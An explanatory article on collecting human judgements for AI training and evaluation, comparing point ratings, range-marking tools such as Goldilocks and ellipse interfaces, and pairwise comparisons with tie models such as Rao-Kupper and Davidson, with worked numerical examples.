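# Ranges and pairwise comparisons as alternatives to point ratings in human feedback

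## What point ratings, ranges and comparisons record

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge qualities that are hard to check by rule, such as how helpful an answer is, how offensive a comment is, or how well a translation reads. These people are called annotators, and the things they judge (responses, comments, images, pairs of words) are called items. Most often, an annotator gives each item a point rating, which is a single position on a scale, such as 4 out of 7 or 62 out of 100. The two main alternatives are ranges and comparisons. A range is a lower and an upper bound between which the item could sit. In a comparison, the annotator judges whether one item is greater than, less than or about equal to another. An answer of "about equal" is a tie, and a comparison that doesn't allow ties is binary.

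The format matters because the answers later become training data or test scores, and nobody can then recover information the format didn't record.

### Where the judgements go

Many human comparisons are used to train reward models. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, and use these to train a reward model, which gives a score to any response. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses score higher. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected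 responses. This loss depends on which response the annotator preferred, but has no term for how strongly they preferred it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It sets the model in training, $\pi$, against a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and treats

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

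as the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The score is high when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference copy, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near that copy. These scores go into the same loss as before, so training widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses. As Lambert notes, plain DPO gives every pair equal weight, which means that a near coin-flip counts as much as an obvious win.

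People also judge finished models. On Arena, a public website, users compare two anonymous responses and can declare a tie. The annual shared evaluation in machine translation has used both comparisons and scores from 0 to 100. AI judges now do much of the scoring, but Lambert observes that people still have to supply the benchmarks and their correct answers, and that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

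### Which answers say "how much"

Comparisons give ordinal data, which show which item is better, while cardinal data also show how much better. The difference between two point ratings measures how much better one item is only if the steps of the scale are equally large. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) illustrates the problem with a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The labels may not be equally far apart, and two items with the same label may not be equally likely. A scale from 0 to 100 removes the coarse steps but doesn't give annotators a calibrated sense of what the numbers mean. The paper's example of this difficulty is placing a tweet between 1 and 100 on a conservative-to-liberal spectrum.

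Comparisons can record roughly how much better one response is than the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two corresponding answers for B. Developers often discard this extra detail. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, in which the researchers still reduced every answer to a win or a loss before training the reward model.

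A range has a position and a width. As with point ratings, equal steps in position may not represent equal differences in the quality being rated. Unlike a point rating, a range also records, through its width, how precisely this annotator could place this item. If the two bounds coincide, the range is equivalent to a point rating from an annotator who was sure.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

Answers about an item may vary because of ambiguity or disagreement. Ambiguity means that an individual annotator can't place the item precisely or tell it from its neighbours, while disagreement means that different annotators place it in different positions.

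Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, gives the example of a photograph so dark that an annotator cannot tell whether there is a person in it. This ambiguity exists even with only one annotator. Two annotators who differ on whether profanity alone makes a comment toxic may each be certain, and their disagreement appears only when someone compares their answers. Ambiguity can also arise without any defect in the item, when the scale is finer than the annotator's opinion. Chen's example is a diner who has no strong opinion of a mediocre restaurant but must choose a number of stars.

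Ambiguity and disagreement are worth separating because they call for different remedies. More context should help an annotator who cannot tell what an item means, while discussion or clearer instructions should help people who read the task differently. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested this by having annotators use ranges to rate the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments. Context, such as an example sentence for each word, reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments on the most ambiguous tenth of the items. Guidelines that annotators wrote after discussing their differences reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. These percentages are unreliable because each tenth is only five items, and items picked for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme on a second measurement anyway. Adding context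 to every item, needed or not, raised disagreement slightly (2.06% and 3.54%). This fits the idea that ambiguity and disagreement need separate treatment, though changes that small could be noise.

### What gets lost in a single number

Annotators differ in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 is high praise from the harshest expert but nearly routine from the most lenient. Subtracting each annotator's average helps if everyone saw a similar mix of items, but it can't distinguish someone who finds most things either superb or awful from someone who just likes the ends of the scale. Comparisons remove the question of what a 4 means, but annotators still differ in how often they call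 a tie. Among the experts who made comparisons, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

The same annotator's scoring can also change over a session. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Since only the order varied, any change in an item's average score had to come from its position. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers may avoid extreme scores at first, in case a more extreme item is still to come, and use more of the scale once they know the range of items. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported a similar effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score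 the next texts as less subjective.

Fatigue may add to this. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row three annotators gave the same sentiment label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The trend was consistent for two of the three annotators, and their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell fastest. The annotators were choosing categories rather than positions on a scale, but there is little reason to think people rating from 0 to 100 tire more slowly.

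One person can give even an identical item very different ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for annotators who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Because this was a search for inconsistencies, it shows that such jumps happen but gives little indication of how often. The more widely used datasets cannot show how common they are, because they rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

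Comparisons can also be inconsistent. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

An annotator who thinks an item could go anywhere from 2 to 8 still has to give one number. They might enter 5 as a compromise, or 3 because the previous item was excellent and this one suffers by contrast. In the dataset, that number looks the same as one from someone who was sure. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) argue in *Goldilocks*, which introduced a tool for collecting ranges, that rating on an absolute scale mixes ambiguity with disagreement. Annotators have to turn the ambiguity into a precise placement, and it then appears as a difference between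 people. It could also appear as a difference between one person's answers on two days, in which case the 87 and the 54 might both have been acceptable to that annotator all along.

Chen and Zhang have annotators mark a range instead of adding a confidence score to a rating, arguing that people are generally poor at estimating their own uncertainty. Marking a range is a more concrete task, since the annotator only has to decide which positions the item could have.

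### Two groups with the same ratings

Suppose four annotators rate an item 2, 2, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Here are two situations that would produce those ratings.

| Annotator | Point rating | Range in case P | Range in case Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [1, 3] | [1, 9] |
| 2 | 2 | [1, 3] | [1, 9] |
| 3 | 8 | [7, 9] | [1, 9] |
| 4 | 8 | [7, 9] | [1, 9] |

Case P shows disagreement with little ambiguity, because each annotator is fairly sure but they fall into two camps. In case Q, the item is hard to place, and all four annotators agree completely, since each would accept anything from 1 to 9. Their ratings differ only because two happened to write 2 and two happened to write 8, perhaps because of what they had just seen, so the case shows ambiguity without disagreement.

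The point ratings are identical in cases P and Q, so anything an analyst computes from them is too. The average is 5 in both, although no annotator in P would accept a 5 and every annotator in Q would. A team that saw the ranges would probably ask the annotators in P to talk to each other, and would look for more context in Q. It would have to guess which to do from the point ratings alone.

More annotators would help somewhat. If people in case Q choose freely within their ranges, some of them will eventually write 5, and nobody in case P will. But hiring enough annotators to tell the cases apart this way is expensive, and the method relies on the assumption that people do choose freely.

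Comparisons can separate the two cases if they allow ties. Suppose everyone is sure that a second item is exactly 5. In case P, two annotators would judge the original item lower and two would judge it higher, while in case Q all four could answer "about equal". Without the tie option, the annotators in case Q have to choose higher or lower, which could easily produce the same two-against-two split as in case P.

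### What point ratings do well

Point ratings can still be a good choice, partly because they require fewer judgments than pairwise comparisons. Each annotator rates each item once, whereas ten items already make 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Researchers can reduce the work by comparing only a sample of the pairs, but Chen and colleagues point out that this adds uncertainty. Point ratings also take little effort or expertise. Chen notes that an annotator can often choose an answer by ruling out the options that are clearly wrong.

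Point ratings are also easy to interpret because each one describes a single item. A moderator can decide to review every comment rated above 7, and raters can score a new item without comparing it to the thousand already rated. A win in a comparison doesn't show how good an item is on its own. Lambert stresses that the preferred response in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

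Some qualities suit a rating better than a comparison. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot study in which annotators were asked which of two responses in a dialogue was more reasonable. They struggled to rank one reasonable response above another consistently. People seem to treat reasonableness as something a response either has or lacks, and the researchers settled on having each turn rated as reasonable or not.

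Point ratings work best when annotators already share the scale. Chen and colleagues had groups of ten annotators place items on scales with ordinary text labels. With positions running from 0 to 1, the average standard error per item was 0.028 for the age of a person in a photograph, on a scale marked in years, compared with 0.073 for the toxicity of comments and 0.064 for how filling a pictured meal looked.

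## How annotators mark a range

To mark a range, an annotator must decide how far an item could move along the scale before its position became wrong. This is a less familiar task than choosing a single point, and range interfaces differ mainly in how much they help with this decision. Goldilocks helps the most, because annotators find each bound by comparing the item with examples already on the scale.

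### Placing an item with Goldilocks

The annotator sees a continuous scale with five to seven previously placed items spread along it. These anchors fix what positions on the scale mean. As the annotator drags a handle along the scale, the tool shows the nearest placed items above and below the handle, side by side with the new item. The anchors help the annotator place the item roughly, and these neighbours help them adjust its position.

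Chen and colleagues divide the work into two steps:

1. To set the lower bound, the annotator starts at the bottom of the scale and moves a handle up past every anchor that is clearly lower than the new item. They stop when they reach one that is higher or too close to call.
2. To set the upper bound, they start at the top and move a second handle down past every anchor that is clearly higher. They stop when they reach one that is lower or too close to call, or when the two handles meet, which means that they are certain of the position.

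The new item then joins the scale, and the annotator can compare later items with it.

Anchors can have ranges too, so the tool must choose where to draw each one. It shows anchors at their upper bounds while the annotator sets the new item's lower bound, and at their lower bounds while the annotator sets the item's upper bound. To see why, suppose a toxicity scale runs from 0 to 100 and has three anchors.

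| Anchor | Its range | Position in step 1 | Position in step 2 | The new comment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [10, 20] | 20 | 10 | clearly more toxic |
| B | [30, 50] | 50 | 30 | too close to call |
| C | [60, 80] | 80 | 60 | clearly less toxic |

On the way up, the annotator passes A at 20 and stops before B at 50, perhaps at 35. On the way down, they pass C at 60 and stop before B at 30, perhaps at 55. The new range, [35, 55], overlaps B's range but not A's or C's, so the ranges overlap only where the annotator couldn't tell the items apart. If the tool drew A at its lower bound in step 1, the annotator could pass it at 10 and stop at 15. The new range would then overlap A's, even though the annotator was sure the new comment was more toxic than A.

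### Starting with an empty scale

The procedure needs items that already have positions, so somebody has to place the first few another way. In what Chen and colleagues call the cold start, the tool draws a random sample of items. The person setting up the scale drops some and draws others until the set is large enough and as varied as possible. They then arrange these items on the scale by comparing them with each other, and can revise any placement. The task designer can do this alone, or recruited annotators can do it and their placements are averaged.

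These first items get single positions instead of ranges. Chen and colleagues tried ranges in pilot studies and found them unworkable, because annotators had nothing to compare the items with. If a starting item is ambiguous, annotators will be unable to say whether many new items rank above or below it, and those items will get wide ranges mostly because of the starting item. Chen and colleagues propose taking the starting items off the scale later and having annotators place them again as new items, but they didn't test this.

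The starting set also has to cover the whole scale. If the most toxic comment in the data turns up only after annotators have filled the scale, they have no room to place it above the previous worst one. When a scale holds many items, a tiny movement of the handle can pass several neighbouring items at once, so Chen and colleagues suggest letting annotators zoom in on part of the scale.

The method depends on quick comparisons between items, which is a more serious limit for people evaluating language models. Photographs and one-sentence comments are easy to compare, but long texts are much harder. Some items can only be meaningfully compared with others from the same source, such as two translations of one paragraph. Answers to unrelated prompts would probably be hard to compare for the same reason.

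### Do example anchors make annotators agree?

Chen and colleagues tested the anchors separately from the ranges. Their first study compared the text-labelled scales described earlier with scales that had seven example items instead of labels. Ten annotators gave each item a single position in each condition. Disagreement is again the average standard error per item, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Text anchors | Example anchors | Change |
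|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| How filling a pictured meal looks | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

All three changes were statistically significant, but the two reductions were modest. Multiplying a standard error from ten people by √10 gives the typical spread between individuals, which for toxicity fell from about 0.23 of the scale to about 0.20. The anchors' positions also came from earlier judgements, and annotators who follow them more closely will agree more whether or not the positions are good.

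The result for age was probably the opposite because people already share a scale for it. Annotators who see a photograph of a 40-year-old instead of the label "40" have to guess the anchor's age as well as the new face's. The annotators with photographs also used less of the scale (59% of its length on average, against 70%). Chen and colleagues suspect that these annotators hesitated to use high positions because they were unsure how old the older anchors were. The finished version of Goldilocks shows text labels and examples together, which seems sensible, although this study didn't test the combination.

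The second study tested whether annotators become more consistent when they can see their own earlier placements. Each annotator placed 20 items, with the first item repeated as the 10th and 20th. Everyone saw three fixed anchors, and half the annotators also saw the items they had already placed, except for the repeated one. On average, annotators moved the repeated item by 0.06 to 0.14 of the scale the second time, depending on the task and condition, and by 0.05 to 0.09 the third time.

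Letting annotators see their own placements had no significant effect on how much this movement shrank. It may have helped the 30% of annotators who had moved the item most at first. For meals, the median annotator's movement fell by 92% with their own placements visible and 74% without, and for toxicity the figures were 81% and 69%. But these groups had only 12 to 15 annotators each, and the age task showed no such benefit.

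### Ellipses, sliders and tick boxes

Other interfaces ask for a range more directly. In *Capturing richer information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021) had people draw an ellipse around part of a line, and the software recorded its leftmost and rightmost points as the bounds. In *DECSYS*, Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues explain that markers appear at the two bounds as soon as someone draws the ellipse, and that the person can then confirm the answer or redraw it. They preferred an ellipse to two separate endpoints because a person can draw it in one movement and think of it as one answer.

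Marking a whole range at once is fast, but people tend to make the range too narrow, according to earlier research that Ellerby and colleagues cite. The same research found that asking for the range in several steps reduces the problem. Goldilocks asks for the bounds separately, so it might reduce the problem too, but none of these studies compared the two methods directly.

A slider with two handles is the simplest option. Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024) used one in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* to ask people how well adjectives such as "sociable" described them. Someone who is reserved at work but lively with friends might set the handles at 40 and 90. The midpoint, 65, is the answer's position, and the distance between the handles, 50, is its width.

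On a scale with a few fixed levels, annotators can instead tick every level they would accept. Ellerby and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Aldrich and colleagues, who let survey respondents select several points on such a scale and concluded that requiring one point forces "a false precision". Adjacent ticks are equivalent to a range, but ticks can also leave a gap. A comment that is either a joke between friends or a serious insult might deserve a 1 or a 6 out of 7 and nothing in between, while a range would also have to include 2 to 5. The disadvantage of ticking levels is that an annotator whose doubt is smaller than one level can't show it.

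### One true value or many

An annotator who marks a range from 2 to 8 may believe that the item has one correct position but not know where in the range it is, or may believe that every position from 2 to 8 applies. The first kind of range is called disjunctive and the second conjunctive. Ellerby and colleagues illustrate the difference with dice. The total of an upcoming roll of two dice will be a single number between 2 and 12, while the faces of one die show all the numbers from 1 to 6.

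Annotators may use a range to express uncertainty about a single value or to describe something that spans several values. A person's age in a photograph is one number, so a range of 30 to 40 expresses uncertainty about it. The word "often" covers a range of probabilities. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, use the example of a group for whom it covers everything from 60% to 80%, and their method for combining people's ranges estimates a shared range instead of a shared point. A range for toxicity could have either meaning. An annotator may think that a comment has a definite level of toxicity that they can't judge without the rest of the conversation, or that it is mild to some readers and vicious to others.

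What an analyst can conclude from a range depends on whether it contains one true value or lists every position that applies. Suppose one annotator marks [2, 6] and another marks [5, 9]. If each range contains one true value, both annotators may be right, in which case the value lies between 5 and 6. If each range lists every position that applies, the annotators contradict each other about everything from 2 to 5 and from 6 to 9. More information should also narrow a range that expresses uncertainty, but it may not narrow a range of positions that all apply.

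The recorded bounds don't show which meaning an annotator intended, so the instructions have to specify it. The ellipse instructions were deliberately open, telling people to draw a wider ellipse for more uncertainty, range or vagueness. Goldilocks is more specific, because each bound marks the point where the annotator can no longer tell the item from its neighbours.

### What makes people mark wider ranges

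Ranges are worth collecting only if their widths reflect something real. To test whether they do, Ellerby and colleagues had 40 people, mostly from one university, answer 63 questions by drawing ellipses on a touchscreen.

The first questions only checked whether people could use the format. Participants looked at a chart of pets' life expectancies, such as 20 to 30 years for a royal python, and reproduced eight of the ranges. The widths they drew had an average correlation of 0.89 with the widths on the chart.

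The next part used pictures of blue and yellow marbles in five rows of seven. Participants drew one ellipse to show how many blue marbles were in each row. At first, six marbles in every row were hidden, then three, then none. This let the researchers vary both kinds of range. Hidden marbles create uncertainty about a definite number, while rows with different numbers of blue marbles make several answers correct at once.

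People drew wider ranges when the visible parts of the rows differed more and when more marbles were hidden. The average correlation between the width they drew and the full span of possible answers was 0.75. In a regression that separated the two effects, a coefficient of 1 meant that width grew in exact proportion. The coefficient was 0.99 for visible differences but only 0.78 for hidden marbles. When many marbles were hidden and the visible parts of the rows also differed, people drew narrower ranges than the sum of the two effects would predict.

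Ellerby and colleagues interpret the 0.78 as overconfidence, which fits much earlier research on estimates. That may be a little harsh, because the instructions never asked for every possible answer. If each hidden marble is equally likely to be blue or yellow, the chance that all six in a row are blue is 1 in 64, and a person could reasonably leave that possibility out. Either way, an annotator's range for an uncertain quantity probably doesn't mark hard limits on the true value.

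The last part tested unclear questions, which are closest to what annotators face. Participants drew wider ranges for:

- the temperature in England with no month given than for July or December;
- how well a rare word such as "garrulous" described them than for "talkative", and wider still for invented words such as "brendacious";
- questions that asked about two things at once, such as liking both books and television, than for questions about either one;
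- the number of cars in a picture than for the number of vehicles, when some of the vehicles were only arguably cars.

They also counted blue marbles in three pictures. On a 100-point scale, their ranges had an average width of 1.9 when every marble had one solid colour, 10.3 when the colours shaded from blue into green, and 20.6 when some marbles were partly blue and partly yellow.

Ambiguous wording doesn't always lead people to mark a wide range. In one question, participants read that a recycling rate of 10% would "increase by 50%", which could mean a rise to 15% or to 60%. The average range was about three times as wide as for a version that said the rate would double, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only a minority marked a range from 15% to 60%. Most people seem to have picked one reading without noticing the other and answered confidently.

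Ranges can only record the doubts that annotators are aware of. If a labelling guideline has a double meaning and annotators don't notice it, each will mark a narrow range, and the ambiguity will appear in the data as disagreement between people.

### Some people always mark wide ranges

Ellerby and colleagues didn't ask anyone to repeat the test, so their results don't show whether people mark similar widths on another day. Kloft, Snijder and Heck gave 224 people the same personality questions twice, six to eight weeks apart. Each person rated some adjectives with a single slider and others with two handles. The adjectives measured extraversion (roughly, how outgoing someone is) and conscientiousness (roughly, how organised and careful they are). The researchers told people to use the width between the handles to show how much their behaviour had varied across situations during the past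 year.

The widths were fairly stable. After a statistical model combined each person's answers into scores, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.81 for extraversion and 0.73 for conscientiousness. The positions also closely matched those from the single slider, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so asking for a range seemed to preserve the information a point rating would have given.

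But people who marked wide ranges for extraversion also marked wide ranges for conscientiousness, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 on the two occasions. The positions of the ranges correlated at only about 0.3. Kloft and colleagues think many people probably have a preferred width and use it for most questions. A stable habit of this kind would also help to explain why the widths were consistent after six weeks. People whose sociability varies a lot may also vary a lot in how organised they are, but the researchers doubt that this could explain such high correlations between widths.

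A follow-up, *Discriminant validity of interval response formats* (Kloft and Heck, 2024), collected ranges for 92 items from seven tasks in personality, estimation and judgement. If everyone had one preferred width, a single factor should have accounted for much of the variation across all the tasks. The study found no strong factor of this kind, and the widths mostly grouped by task. According to Kloft, Siepe and Heck, the two personality scales again shared a factor, while tasks such as forecasting votes and estimating health risks had their own. So people do adjust their widths to the task. But they could still have a habitual width within each task, and annotators usually spend a whole session on one task.

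These findings can be reconciled with the ellipse experiments. Ellerby and colleagues compared the same people's answers to different questions, and a person who always draws wide ellipses can still draw a wider one for an invented word. Kloft and colleagues looked at differences between people, where habits matter much more. Widths are therefore better evidence about which items an annotator found hard than about which annotator was more certain. A range 20 points wide suggests confidence if the annotator normally marks 40, but doubt if the annotator normally marks 5. Comparing each width with the annotator's average would help correct for these habits, provided the annotators saw similar items.

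If widths measure ambiguity, they should also differ from a measure of disagreement. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an item's average width and the spread of other people's point ratings for it. This result fits the idea that the two are separate, but widths that were mostly noise would also have produced it.

### How much effort annotators report

People in the ellipse experiments liked the format. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 4.18 for "easy to use", 4.35 for letting them communicate their answer, 4.53 for liking it overall, and 2.05 for "unnecessarily complex". These scores have no comparison group, but in *Do People Prefer to Give Interval-Valued or Point Estimates and Why?*, Ellerby and Wagner (2021) had people do a simple estimation task with both an ellipse and an ordinary slider, and the ellipse did better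 on all four questions. One likely reason is that people who are unsure don't have to agonise over which single number to choose.

Those ratings don't carry over to Goldilocks, which takes longer than a point rating and requires a training example before annotators begin. The ratings also come from sessions in which participants answered 63 ellipse questions in about 30 to 40 minutes, whereas annotators may do the same task for days. Even then, some participants responded to invented words by marking only the centre of the scale, as they might on an ordinary questionnaire, while most circled the whole line. Ellerby and colleagues expect that fatigue could make this more common in longer surveys. A narrow range might then mean only that a tired annotator had gone back to giving point ratings.

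## Comparisons that allow "about equal"

Annotators who compare two items don't have to place either one on a scale. But their comparisons only produce results such as "A beat B" and "B tied with C", and turning these into scores requires a model of how people choose.

### From wins to scores

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. In his model, every item has a true score $s$, and a judge perceives the difference between two scores with a random error that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The judge then picks whichever item seems better. The chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

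$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of the error and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Errors often reverse the order of two items with similar scores, but rarely of two items that are far apart. This is how answers that record only an order can yield distances: the larger the gap, the more consistently judges pick the same item.

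The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve in place of the Gaussian one:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $\lambda_i = e^{s_i}$ is the item's strength. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. With a score gap of 2, the better item is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as strong as the other, so it wins 7.4 out of every 8.4 comparisons, or 88%. Thurstone's model gives the same 88% if $\tau$ is 1.7, and the two curves stay close except at very large gaps.

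Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the observed results most likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, these scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number of wins.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Analysts therefore choose a zero point by convention. For example, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) makes the scores add up to zero. As a result, ten terrible answers can get the same scores as ten excellent ones.

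Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine how a reward model's scores for different prompts relate. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 5 from every response to another would not change any predicted comparison between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to an answer about tax, the comparisons gave no evidence that the poem was better.

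Scores within one set of items have the same problem if the comparisons fall into separate groups. If annotators compare essays only with essays and jokes only with jokes, there is no basis for scoring any essay against any joke. To score all the items on one scale, a chain of compared pairs must link every item to every other.

Even a connected graph may not give every item a finite score. Hunter cites a stricter condition from 1957, which requires that for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Suppose A and B each beat the other sometimes, but both always beat C. Lowering C's score always improves the fit, so its best estimate is minus infinity. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the scores are bounded.

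Connectivity can also be a matter of degree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a dataset's comparisons cover the differences a reward model will later have to score. They trained the same simple reward model separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested it on general instructions from one of them, UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had low connectivity to the test pairs and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback gave the best result, 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps between the scores of paired responses. The four datasets differ in too many ways to show that connectivity caused these results, but low coverage is a plausible reason for the two lowest accuracies.

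### Two models of a tie

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each item. This often works well enough for estimating scores, but the Bradley-Terry model still can't predict how often people will call a tie. Two older extensions of the model make that prediction possible.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that judges can't perceive small differences. A judge estimates the gap between two items, with some error, and calls a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, the chances are

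$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j} = \sigma(s_i - s_j - \alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\lambda_i\lambda_j}{(\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j)(\lambda_j + \nu\lambda_i)}$$

The win curve is the ordinary Bradley-Terry curve shifted by $\alpha$, because an item now wins only if it seems better by more than the threshold.

Davidson (1970) started from a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper's version loses: the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of the two strengths. He kept this property and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win chances, which is the square root of their product. This gives

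$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}$$

The two $\nu$s are on different scales. Ties disappear at $\nu = 1$ in the Rao-Kupper model and at $\nu = 0$ in Davidson's. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) set $\nu$ to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so equally good items tie half the time in both models.

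With these settings, $\alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in the Rao-Kupper model. At a score gap of 2, the better item wins with probability $\sigma(2 - \alpha) = \sigma(0.90) = 0.71$, loses with probability $\sigma(-2 - \alpha) = \sigma(-3.10) = 0.04$, and ties with probability 0.25. In Davidson's model, the same gap gives strengths of $e^2 = 7.39$ and 1, and a tie term of $2\sqrt{7.39} = 5.44$. Dividing each by their total, 13.83, gives probabilities of 0.53 for a win, 0.39 for a tie and 0.07 for a loss.

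| Score gap | Model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rao-Kupper | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Davidson | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | – | 0.12 |
| 4 | Rao-Kupper | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Davidson | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Bradley-Terry | 0.98 | – | 0.02 |

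The probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap widens. At a gap of 4, it is still about one in five, compared with one in twenty under Rao-Kupper.

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that the fit of Davidson's model depends only on the total number of ties and on each item's wins plus half its ties. So if every item meets every other item equally often, the ranking is the same as in a league that awards two points for a win and one for a tie.

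The assumption that equal items tie half the time is for convenience, and an analyst with real ties can estimate $\nu$ instead. If equal items tied only 20% of the time, $\nu$ would be 1.5 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.25 in Davidson's. But *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one tie parameter couldn't capture how ties varied across pairs of chatbots. Giving every pair its own parameter risks overfitting, so the paper proposes a compromise with fewer parameters. One shared threshold would also poorly describe the experts mentioned earlier, some of whom called ties often and others never.

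### Dropping ties and forcing a choice

Developers often discard ties or never offer the option. The models above show what each practice does to the scores.

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates differences under the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the analyst drops the ties. If people behave as in Davidson's model, the better item wins 88% of the remaining comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers the gap correctly. If they behave as in the Rao-Kupper model, the better item wins 94%, and the fit gives a gap of about 2.8.

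Forcing a choice has the opposite effect and shrinks the estimated gaps. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a mental coin whenever they would have called a tie. The better item then gets its wins plus half the ties, or 83% in the example, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of only 1.6. With $\nu = 3$, small gaps shrink by about a quarter of their size, while large gaps shrink by at most 0.51. Under Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, the same coin flips cut every gap exactly in half, which preserves the relative distances between items.

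The weak part of this argument is the assumption that annotators flip a coin when they see no difference in quality. They may instead pick the longer answer, or the one on the left. Their forced choices would then add a consistent preference for length or position, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't average it away.

### A chain of ties can hide a difference

People can judge A about equal to B, and B about equal to C, but still prefer A to C. In a standard example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups that range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The drinker can't tell any cup from its neighbour, so comparing neighbours gives 400 ties, but the drinker still prefers the first cup to the last.

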